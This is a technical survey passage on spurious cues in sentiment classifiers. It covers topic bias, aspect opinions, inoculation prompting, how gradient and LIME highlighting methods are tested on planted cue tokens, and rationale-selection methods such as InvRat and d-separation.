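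The changes in bias are better evidence of a learned shortcut than the biases on the original data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute the high original bias for shoe style to uneven labels in the training set. But GPT-3.5, which they did not train on the reviews, had a bias of 11.6 points on the same topic when prompted with eight balanced examples. The words most closely associated with style included "stylish", "comfort" and "frumpy", which are themselves opinions, so positive reviews that mention style may simply be easier to recognise as positive. When the eight examples were skewed, GPT-3.5's bias rose by only one point.

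Aiming for zero bias can also reduce accuracy. In the kitchen and toy example, the classifier that made the best use of the base rate labelled every lukewarm kitchen review positive and every lukewarm toy review negative. On those reviews, it had the highest possible accuracy but also the largest bias the measure allows, 200 points.

A model can respond to a topic even when each review mentions it in different words. After training on the shoe reviews, DistilBERT represented words for the same topic, such as "maroon" and "teal", with similar numbers. If reviews that mention colour are mostly positive, whatever the model learns from "maroon" will partly apply to "teal" as well.

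An attempt to remove the bias supports this account. Hiding the ten words most closely associated with each topic reduced DistilBERT's average bias only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, over the eight topics where it had been above one point. It is also hard to highlight a cue that so many words can carry. The researchers had more success when they added reviews, using ChatGPT to insert the topic into reviews with the rarer label. For instance, it added a remark about a small café with limited choices to a complaint about a zoo. This lowered the average bias to 2.7 points, and the bias for music from 12.1 to 4.1. The bias for style fell only from 11.6 to 9.2, which would be expected if much of it had never come from the proportion of labels. The added reviews did not reliably help Llama 2, whose bias on music rose from 5.4 to 8.0.

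### Opinions about something else

A review often contains several opinions, and a classifier asked about one aspect may use an opinion about something else. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, studied BERT on sentences from restaurant and laptop reviews. Each input paired a sentence with a question naming an aspect, such as the quality of the food. The label gave the sentiment towards that aspect only, as positive, negative or neutral.

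Annotators had already marked the words that expressed each opinion. Wagner and Foster hid different parts of the sentences, in the training data as well as the test data, and trained twelve new classifiers for each version. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| Words left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| only the opinion about the aspect in question | 90.1% |
| the opinions about all aspects, and nothing else | 87.5% |
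| the whole sentence | 84.6% |
| everything except the opinion about the aspect in question | 78.1% |
| everything except the opinions | 72.8% |
| none | 69.3% |

The gap between 78.1% and 72.8% comes from opinions about other aspects. In a sentence that praises both the food and the prices, the word "great" about the food still predicts the opinion of the prices fairly well after the researchers hide "very reasonable". Only about 15% of the sentences discuss more than one aspect, so a difference of 5.3 points over the whole test set is considerable. This is a version of the base-rate mechanism because praise for the food raises the starting odds that the reviewer liked the prices, just as ratings of a beer's smell and appearance rise and fall together. The cue misleads when someone likes a restaurant's location and dislikes its service.

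The bottom row isolates the base rate because every word was hidden. The classifiers could still use the product type, the aspect and the sentence length, and they scored 3.5 points above the 65.8% that comes from always answering "positive".

Because each version had its own classifiers, these figures show what BERT can learn to use when the better evidence is missing, but not directly what the ordinary classifier does with a complete sentence. However, the ordinary classifier was 5.5 points less accurate than the one that received only the relevant opinion, so the rest of the sentence evidently lowers its accuracy. Wagner and Foster reasonably conclude that it does not rely on the relevant opinion alone.

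### Naming the cue in the training prompt

Rebalancing requires adding or deleting reviews. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) kept the skewed data and changed the instructions that accompanied it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate CeBaB restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In their training set, every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the pattern easier to learn. The test set reversed the pattern, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings.

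This cue is much stronger than the one that barely affected Llama 2 on the same restaurant reviews. In the Llama 2 case, only the reviews that mentioned ambiance had uniform labels, and the text came without a list of topics. Here, the presence of one word in the list was enough to separate high ratings from low ones, and the review was needed only to choose between neighbouring ratings. Llama 3 learned the pattern, and it rated reviews with the pattern reversed less accurately than a copy trained on data without the pattern.

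To remedy this, the researchers stated the pattern in the training prompt, for example with the sentence "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," and removed the sentence before testing. The best of the six wordings they tried recovered most of the lost accuracy. Sentences about an unrelated topic, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit did not come from just adding a sentence. Telling the model only at test time that any review could have any rating, regardless of category, made little difference.

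It seems odd that telling a model to rely on a cue should stop it from doing so later. The explanation that Wichers and colleagues sketch resembles the arithmetic of the film ratings, where the push on a weight shrank as the classifier's error shrank. Let the reliance on ambiance be the extra rating the model gives to a review for mentioning it. Their formula is:

reliance after training = reliance before + k × (reliance that the data reward − reliance with the instruction, before training)

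The number k measures how much of the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. In a separate toy experiment, it was close to 1. For illustration, suppose the data reward a reliance of 2 points, and the untrained model shows 0.2 points normally and 1.5 when an instruction in the prompt describes the pattern. Ordinary training raises the model's reliance by 1.8 points, to 2. Training with the instruction raises it by only 0.5, because the instruction already accounts for most of the pattern. If k is 1, the model then ends at 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on a normal prompt.

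The formula implies that the more strongly a sentence makes the untrained model rely on the cue, the better the sentence should work. The correlation between the two was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment but weaker in the paper's experiments on other tasks. Stating the pattern as a fact also worked better than instructing the model to give higher ratings.

A later objection is that everything the model learned, including the useful part, may be tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even arbitrary fixed prompts can keep learned behaviour from appearing once the prompt is removed. In their tests of seven setups, varying the prompt's wording during training reduced this effect but also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour.

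The objection probably explains only a small part of the restaurant result. The model performed much better on the ordinary prompt than it did before training, which should not have happened if nothing had carried over. The poor results with unrelated sentences are also evidence against the objection. As a side effect of the training, the treated model relied on the cue more than an untreated one when a test prompt explicitly asked for higher ratings for ambiance. A similar experiment with food as the cue also succeeded without a list of topics, so the method does not need the list, though someone must have identified the cue beforehand and described it in words.

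## Do highlighting methods find a planted cue?

A developer can warn a model about a cue only after finding it, and highlighting methods are commonly used to find cues. Natural reviews are poorly suited to testing these methods because, if a method highlights "pizza", nobody knows for certain whether the classifier used the word. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the classifier uses it, and check whether the method ranks it first.

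### How the four methods score a token

A neural classifier turns each token i into a vector xᵢ, a list of numbers (768 in the version of BERT that Bastings and colleagues tested). It computes a single number, the logit f, from all the vectors and converts this into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ). Each highlighting method measures in its own way how much the output depends on xᵢ.

The gradient norm uses the gradient gᵢ, a list of how fast f rises as each number in xᵢ rises. The token's score is the length of this list:

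‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

A large norm means a small change to the token's vector can move the output a lot. The score does not show the direction in which the output moves, because a norm is never negative.

Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's gradient by the matching number in its vector and adds up the products, gᵢ · xᵢ. The result is negative for a token that counts against the label. Positive and negative products can also cancel. Suppose one token has the gradient (3, −3) and the vector (0.5, 0.4), and another has the gradient (1, 1) and the vector (0.6, 0.5). The gradient norms are 4.24 and 1.41, so the first token ranks higher by norm. The products add up to 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so gradient times input ranks the second token higher.

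Integrated gradients address a problem known as saturation. Once a classifier is almost certain, its probability hardly reacts to small changes, so the gradient can be close to zero even for the word that made it certain. The method starts from a baseline b, an input meant to carry no information, such as a row of zeros or of mask tokens. It moves from there to the real input in m equal steps, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

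score of token i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

A classifier that reads a single number x and outputs the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ˣ) has a gradient of about 0.0013 at x = 2, so gradient times input gives a score of only 0.003. With a baseline of 0 and enough steps, integrated gradients gives 0.50, which is how much the probability rises between the baseline and the input.

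LIME needs no gradients. It runs the classifier on, for instance, 1,000 copies of the review with random tokens masked or deleted, and fits this linear formula to the outputs:

w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy still contains token i and 0 otherwise. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The fitted weight wᵢ is the token's score.

All four descriptions leave some settings unspecified, such as how to reduce a gradient to one number, which baseline to use, and how many copies to make.

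### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue in SST-2, IMDB and the toxicity comments, one kind at a time:

- **Single token:** the invented token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

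The two-token cues imitate ratings, since a "3" by itself does not make a review negative but "3 out of 10" does.

The researchers enlarged the datasets by 20% with artificial examples. To make each one, they drew a text from the original data, inserted the cue at random positions and set the label according to the cue, ignoring the original label. In about half of the added film reviews, the label therefore contradicts the text, and a classifier can get those right only by learning the cue. For the two-token cues, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier would also see that token where it did not determine the label.

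Two checks then establish that the classifier relies on the cue. The classifier should label nearly every text correctly in a test set where all texts contain the cue, and the same kind of network trained on clean data should do no better than chance on that set. The second check rules out other words as the source of the high accuracy. BERT passed both checks for all nine combinations of dataset and cue, and so did an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of highlighting methods, describes the protocol as valuable because it supplies a known answer about what the model relies on.

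Bastings and colleagues scored each ranking in two ways. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. Mean rank is the average rank of the cue's lowest-ranked token. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other ninth, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 9. The best possible rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

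### Results on film reviews

The table gives precision for the two sets of film reviews. Integrated gradients uses the logit, 100 steps and a baseline of mask tokens (BERT) or unknown-word tokens (LSTM). LIME uses 3,000 copies of each review, with unknown-word tokens in place of the hidden words.

| Classifier and method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
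|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
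| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For BERT, the gradient norm is close to perfect. Its precision is 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine settings, including those with toxicity comments, and 0.87 at worst. In that worst case the mean rank still rounds to 2, so a cue token that missed the top two was usually just below them. Gradient times input has a precision between 0.29 and 0.59 in all nine settings. Someone using it would have to read 189 tokens down the ranking on average to see both tokens of an ordered pair in an IMDB review.

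The methods rank differently on the LSTM. Gradient times input finds the single token every time, while the gradient norm drops to about 0.5 on the two-token cues. The gradient norm seems to nearly always find one of the two tokens and miss the other, since the mean rank for the ordered pair in IMDB is 50. A developer who found "#0" but not the token that activates it would probably test "#0" alone, see no effect and conclude that the highlight was a false alarm.

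A method that succeeds with one token may fail with two, even on the same network and dataset. On IMDB, gradient times input falls from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. Its mean rank in the second case is 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking. A method with signed scores can do worse than chance because it ranks a token with a negative score below all the irrelevant ones.

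Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm suits BERT because BERT has residual connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged and may make the gradients less noisy. They did not test this explanation. They also trained each network only once, so chance may explain the gap between 0.96 and 0.99, though it is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.29.

The settings matter about as much as the choice of method. For BERT and the single token in IMDB, integrated gradients has a precision of 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens, which normally fill up short inputs. With mask tokens, computing the gradients from the probability instead of the logit lowers the precision to 0.80. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 changes little. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients has the same precision for BERT as gradient times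 input, which needs only one gradient. LIME does benefit from more copies. On the ordered pair in IMDB, its precision for BERT rises from 0.44 with 100 copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000.

### Back to "eastwood"

These results should help interpret the film-review sentence in which four methods disagree about the name "eastwood", since that classifier is also a BERT model trained on SST-2. The gradient norm ranks the name first, and gradient times input and LIME rank it last.

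The planted-cue results could justify ignoring gradient times input. However, two methods can both pass this test and still contradict each other on a natural word. The gradient norm and LIME found the single planted token in SST-2 in 99% and 98% of cases, respectively, but their results for "eastwood" are at opposite extremes.

Part of the disagreement may arise because LIME weights are signed and gradient norms are not. A token that pushes strongly against the predicted label can have both the largest gradient norm and the most negative LIME weight, in which case both methods would be right. A developer who compares only the rankings would not notice this.

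### A dispute over settings

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, also from 2021, reports a far worse result for a similar test. The researchers planted ordinary words in 30% of the training sentences from SST, adding "dragon" to positive sentences and "lizard" to negative ones. For BERT, the planted word was the top-ranked token in 12.1% of these sentences with plain gradients and 13.5% with integrated gradients.

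Bastings and colleagues blame the other team's configuration, which scored each token by averaging the numbers in its gradient instead of taking the gradient's norm (its length). Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, so a token with the gradient (3, −3) scores zero even though the classifier is sensitive to it. The other team chose the average because it distinguishes tokens that favour a prediction from tokens that count against it, which a norm cannot do.

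Averaging is a poor choice for this purpose, as the reply says. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the gradient method's precision on the single token in SST-2 from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43. But that is still more than three times 12.1%, so averaging probably isn't the whole explanation.

How the words were planted may explain some of the rest. "Dragon" always appeared in sentences that were positive anyway, so the classifier could label them correctly using the sentiment words, "dragon" or both. In the protocol of Bastings and colleagues, half of the added reviews contradict their labels, which forces the classifier to use the cue. The "dragon" experiment also had no equivalent of the two checks. If the classifier relied mostly on "wonderful" in some sentence, a method that ranked "wonderful" above "dragon" was correct, but the experiment counted it as a miss. The 12%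 could therefore reflect a bad method, a classifier that used the planted words less than the researchers assumed, or both.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the evaluator knows which token to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user does not know. They worked only with images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of the training images. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of the predictions to the cue's class. For a clean network, the figure had to be below 10%.

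Highlighting methods for images produce a heatmap. The researchers compared heatmaps using a similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 indicates a weak resemblance and anything above 0.75 a strong one. An ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. On hand X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps of such networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 against this ideal, depending on the method. So the methods could confirm a visible cue that the user already suspected, but they were unreliable for the blurred background even when the user knew about it.

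But false alarms were common. On the same X-rays, heatmaps from clean networks, which did not use the tag, had a similarity to the ideal of between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more cleanly for the network that did not use it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71).

To imitate a user who does not know the cue, the researchers also compared the two kinds of network on images without it. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert such a user. Their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which by their own rule of thumb means the heatmaps looked rather different. But a developer normally has just one network and no clean version to compare it with, and a heatmap of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence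 Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw heatmaps. Telling people about possible cues did not lower the median below 3. The heatmaps made people a little more sceptical, but not enough to reject the classifier.

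It is unclear how far this applies to text, where a reader can at least name the highlighted word. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* provides the closest evidence, a small user study with adjectives, first names or pronouns planted in IMDB reviews. The participants were nine graduate students experienced with such models, who knew that certain words went with a label but not which ones. For each task, they saw explanations for ten reviews the classifier had misclassified, and they could test it on their own texts. With integrated gradients, they identified the planted words 31.6% of the time. The study used the averaging that Bastings and colleagues criticise, so better settings might have helped.

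### Newer experiments

Later studies have varied the test rather than repeating it in full, and have mostly used small models. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) left out the cue. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on randomly labelled, meaningless strings of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order. With nothing to learn, the classifiers performed at chance level. If the highlights reflected only what the classifiers had learned from the data, the top-ranked token should have been equally likely to appear in any position.

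When the networks were trained on random noise, all six highlighting methods still picked out some tokens more often than chance would explain. For ModernBERT, for example, the plain gradient highlighted the first token far more often than others, while integrated gradients spread their highlights more evenly but marked full stops more often than commas. Some of this may be faithful to the network, because a network trained on noise can still respond more to some positions than to others. But the methods disagreed about the same trained network, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. Someone who finds that a method often highlights the first word of reviews should therefore check whether it does the same on random data.

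Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue in training data for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They replaced actors' names in short excerpts from IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive excerpts and another only in negative ones. Planting names in 0.3% of the 24,862 training excerpts was enough to create a shortcut. The classifier correctly labelled 84% of positive test excerpts with their original names, but only 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original names. With names planted in 1% of the training data, it mislabelled every excerpt that had a misleading name.

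The researchers then traced the effect inside the model by swapping its internal values between runs with the planted name and runs with a random name. Much of the effect came from a few attention heads, components that pass information from one token to another. These heads reacted to the name and pushed the output towards a label before the model had processed the whole text. Using this finding, Eshuijs and colleagues developed a fifth kind of highlighting method, which traces the contributions of such heads to individual tokens. They report that it detects shortcuts effectively, but they designed it around how one small model handles planted names, so it may suit this kind of cue better than others.

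Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored features inside the model instead of tokens. They used GPT-2 Small on SST-2 and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features meant to be easier to interpret. They made small edits to sentences so they knew what had changed, then measured how well the scores identified the change, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.792 when an edit inserted sentiment but only 0.520 when it deleted some. Token highlights have a similar problem with missing text. If a classifier has learned that reviews without a rating tend to be negative, a review without one has no rating token to highlight.

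### From planted tokens to natural cues

Finding a planted token is an easy test for a highlighting method, because in the artificial reviews that token alone determines the label. A method that fails this test is a poor choice for finding similar cues in the same kind of classifier. Natural cues are harder to test because the rest of the text also affects the label. The misleading actor's name lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 30 points, so in most excerpts it did not change whether the label was right, and there is no way to know how high a method should have ranked the name in each of them.

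The same problem arises with ratings in IMDB reviews. In 100 test reviews that contained a rating, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* found a number among the five top-ranked tokens 64% of the time with plain gradients and 78% with integrated gradients. Deleting the rating changed the predicted label in only 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with the opposite extreme changed the label in 38%. It is hard to tell from these results whether 78% is too low or too high.

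The protocol of Bastings and colleagues also scores methods only on texts where the classifier uses the cue. A method that always ranked the strangest token first would score very well, but it would wrongly flag unusual names in real reviews. One could test for this by planting tokens unrelated to the label and counting how often a method highlights them.

Some cues can't be located in particular tokens. Bastings and colleagues limited their test to lexical cues partly because highlights are scores for tokens, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts. The styles that Zhou and colleagues planted in Yelp reviews are even harder to capture with highlights. When a whole review imitates Hemingway, the cue is in the sentence length and plain word choice throughout, so there is no short list of correct tokens to compare a ranking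 with.

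## Why do self-chosen rationales pick up cues?

A select-then-predict model, unlike a highlighting method, chooses its own rationales during training. Training rewards it for selecting any short piece of text that predicts the label, whether that text is genuine evidence or a spurious cue.

### The training objective

In the model of Lei and colleagues, the selector gives each word of the review a probability of being kept. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask, a list z₁, …, zₙ with a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each dropped one. The predictor turns the kept words into a rating ŷ between 0 and 1. If the true rating is y, the cost of the mask is:

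(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second counts the kept words. The third counts the switches between kept and dropped words, so a phrase is penalized less than the same number of scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice λ₁.

The invented review "Ordered the pizza again. Slow service, but the crust was delicious" shows how these terms trade off. Suppose that across the training reviews the dish predicts the label with 90% accuracy and the sentiment word with 85% accuracy, and that their errors are independent given the label. A predictor given only the dish minimizes its average squared error by outputting 0.9 or 0.1, for an error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Selecting "pizza" is penalized for two switches because the word is in the middle of the review, while selecting "delicious" is penalized for only one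 because it is the last word.

| Words kept | Average error | Penalty | Total if λ₁ = 0.0003 | Total if λ₁ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | 0.128 | 3λ₁ | 0.128 | 0.158 |
| "pizza" | 0.090 | 5λ₁ | 0.092 | 0.140 |
| both | 0.067 | 8λ₁ | 0.069 | 0.147 |

With the low penalty, the rationale with the lowest total loss contains both words. With the higher one, a second word would add more penalty than it would save in prediction loss, so only "pizza" remains.

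The search for a mask with low loss can make the problem worse. A review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible masks, so training samples a few and makes those with lower loss more likely. The predictor learns from the words the selector passes to it. If the selector happens to pass mostly dish words early on, the predictor gets better at predicting sentiment from dish words than from other words, which further lowers the loss of masks that select dish words.

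Lei and colleagues weakened the correlations between the beer ratings by choosing which reviews to train on. For each aspect, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its rating from the others, and kept only the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews where the formula did worst. On that data, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. These results are good, but the most obvious cue was weak in those reviews.

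Later papers express the aim as the maximum mutual information criterion. It chooses the rationale Z, within a length limit, that maximises

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before reading anything, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. If the two labels are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. A rationale that predicts either label correctly 90% of the time leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with the label is 0.531 bits. The calculation uses only how often Z and Y occur together, so the result is the same whether or not Z is the reason for the label.

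### Three passages that predict equally well

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a beer review labeled with its smell rating. Three passages in the review could predict that label. The smell passage describes what is being rated. The smell rating also influences the overall verdict. The palate passage has no direct connection with the smell rating, but it tends to agree with the other two passages.

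Their toy example reduces each passage to favourable or unfavourable:

- **Smell:** The passage is favourable in half of the reviews, and the label agrees with it 90% of the time.
- **Overall:** The verdict agrees with the label 90% of the time, whichever label it is. Since the two labels are equally common, a favourable verdict also means a 90% chance of a positive label.
- **Palate:** The passage is favourable if the other two both are, unfavourable if neither is, and decided by a coin toss if they disagree. When the label is positive, the other two are both favourable in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of reviews and disagree in 18%. The palate passage is therefore favourable in 81% + 9% = 90%.

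Each passage provides 0.531 bits about the label, so the criterion has no reason to prefer the smell passage.

Now suppose there is a second group of reviews, such as those of a better brand, in which 60% of the smell passages are favourable. Chang and colleagues call such a group an environment. They assume that the smell passage predicts the label exactly as before because it is the true cause. Everything else follows by arithmetic. Out of 1,000 reviews, 600 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.1 = 580 now have a positive label, and the passages line up with the labels like this:

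| Passage | Favourable: label positive / negative | Share positive | Unfavourable: label negative / positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 540 / 60 | 90.0% | 360 / 40 | 90.0% |
| Overall | 522 / 42 | 92.6% | 378 / 58 | 86.7% |
| Palate | 531 / 51 | 91.2% | 369 / 49 | 88.3% |

Only the smell passage still matches the label 90% of the time, both when it is favourable and when it is unfavourable. The overall verdict still agrees with 90% of positive and 90% of negative labels, but because there are now more positive labels, a favourable verdict is right more often and an unfavourable one less often. The same base-rate effect made a lukewarm sentence mean different things for kitchenware and toys.

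All three passages still point to the right label in 900 of the 1,000 reviews, so comparing only their accuracy in the two environments would reveal nothing. The difference is in the probabilities attached to each answer.

Chang and colleagues add a condition to the criterion. The rationale should still predict the label as well as possible, but given the rationale, knowing the environment should not help predict the label any further. Neither the overall verdict nor the palate passage meets this condition alone. In the toy example, the smell passage and the verdict together do meet it, and they predict the label better than the smell passage alone, so a selector with room for both would keep both. The condition excludes the verdict only if the environments also differ in how often the verdict agrees with the smell rating, which Chang and colleagues expect of real data.

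### Training with environments

Their method, called InvRat, uses three networks, or players. The selector chooses the rationale. One predictor sees only the rationale, and the other also sees which environment the review came from. Both predictors try to make their own prediction loss as small as possible. The selector minimises

L₁ + λ · max(0, L₁ − L₂)

where L₁ is the loss of the predictor that does not know the environment and L₂ is the loss of the one that does. If the selector sends the palate passage, the second predictor can adjust its probabilities to the environment and gets a lower loss, so the selector pays a penalty. If it sends the smell passage, the extra information is useless and the penalty is zero.

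The difference between the two predictors can be small. With equal numbers of reviews from the two toy environments, the overall verdict leaves 0.4673 bits of uncertainty for the first predictor and 0.4656 for the second. Training noise would easily hide a difference of 0.0017 bits, so in practice the environments have to differ much more than these two, or λ has to be large.

Chang and colleagues first tested the method with a planted cue. They split the IMDB training reviews at random into two environments and put a comma or a full stop at the beginning of each sentence. The mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the test reviews, it agreed only 10% to 30% of the time, so a classifier that relied on it would usually be wrong.

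| Model | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the planted mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain select-then-predict | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| InvRat | 87.1% | 0% |

The plain model evidently used other words too, since the marks alone would have given at most 30% accuracy. InvRat removed the cue completely, but under favourable conditions. The cue was a single token whose rate differed sharply between environments, and the researchers chose the settings using validation reviews in which the marks carried no information.

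The plain model's rationales are more useful than InvRat's for finding cues. They included the punctuation in more than three-quarters of the test reviews, and a reader would have recognized at once that a comma has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. InvRat's rationales don't reveal that the training data contained this pattern.

The beer experiment used a natural cue. Chang and colleagues deliberately chose the reviews with correlated aspect ratings that Lei and colleagues had avoided. They ranked reviews by how well the ratings for other aspects predicted the target rating, then took 5,000 from the most predictable quarter as one environment and 5,000 from the next quarter as the other. They checked the rationales on reviews that people had annotated. The table gives rationale F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people marked) and recall (the share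 of marked words that the model selected).

| Words selected | Appearance: plain / InvRat | Smell: plain / InvRat | Palate: plain / InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 / 29.4 | 20.3 / 32.4 | 21.4 / 24.9 |
| 20 | 12.3 / 53.5 | 34.3 / 42.6 | 21.6 / 48.0 |
| 30 | 29.3 / 60.7 | 48.0 / 53.8 | 24.5 / 33.9 |

InvRat improved every score, though by very different amounts, and accuracy on the labels hardly reflects these differences. With 20-word rationales for appearance, another earlier method that Chang and colleagues tested reached 82.6% accuracy on the validation reviews, slightly above InvRat's 81.3%. Yet its rationales scored only 14.5, because they were mostly about something other than the beer's appearance.

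### Where environments come from

Chang and colleagues suggest using beer brands as environments because some brands look better and others taste better. Instead of brands, their experiment used separate ratings for the other aspects, which most review datasets do not have. Splitting a dataset at random would not help either, because every natural cue would be about equally common in both halves. The random split of the film reviews worked only because the researchers planted the marks at different rates in the two halves.

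The environments must also leave the meaning of genuine evidence unchanged. Product categories, the obvious choice for Amazon reviews, can violate this. "Quiet" is usually praise for a blender but criticism of a loudspeaker, so a predictor given only that word would do better if it were also given the category. InvRat would therefore penalise the selector for choosing "quiet", even though the word is genuine evidence.

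*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that dividing the data usefully requires knowing beforehand how the misleading features relate to the genuine ones. It adds that any division deals with only a limited set of misleading features, and cites theoretical work according to which hardly any division could eliminate them all. This seriously limits the method's use for finding unknown cues, although the user of InvRat does not have to name the cue, only to find groups of reviews in which it relates differently to the sentiment label.

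### Asking what the dropped text would add

Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no environments. If the rationale contains everything that directly causes the label, the rest of the review should add no information about the label, so a prediction from the rationale should match one from the full review. In a causal diagram, such a rationale "d-separates" the label from the rest of the review, meaning that it blocks every path that could carry information between them.

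In their method, a single predictor learns to predict the label from both full reviews and rationales. The selector then learns to choose rationales that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when their probabilities are identical. If the selector chose only the palate passage, the two predictions would differ because the smell passage also affects the prediction.

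This criterion is nearly the same as maximum mutual information. With exact probabilities, the average divergence between the two predictions is H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X), where Z is the rationale and X is the full review. The second term does not depend on the rationale, so minimizing the divergence means minimizing H(Y | Z), which maximizing mutual information already does. In the toy example of Chang and colleagues, the divergence is the same for all three passages, so the new criterion cannot be used to choose among them either.

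The method nevertheless did considerably better on the correlated beer reviews. These are the rationale F1 scores when each model selects about 20% of the words:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain select-then-predict | 42.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| InvRat | 62.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| FR | 79.6 | 65.2 | 45.3 |
| D-separation | 82.3 | 72.8 | 50.5 |

The first two rows come from an earlier paper with different settings, so they do not match the 2020 figures and are only roughly comparable with the rest of the table.

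The new method most likely does better because it searches better. Its predictor also trains on full reviews, so it learns to read words that the selector has not yet sent, and an early chance selection is less likely to reinforce itself. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as training getting stuck. In their example, a comment on taste predicts the smell rating with 75.6% accuracy and a comment on smell predicts it with 90%, so maximum mutual information would already choose the right passage if training could find it. The scores of FR, a 2022 method, also fit this explanation. FR targets correlations that the selector creates, not cues in the data, yet it beat InvRat on every aspect.

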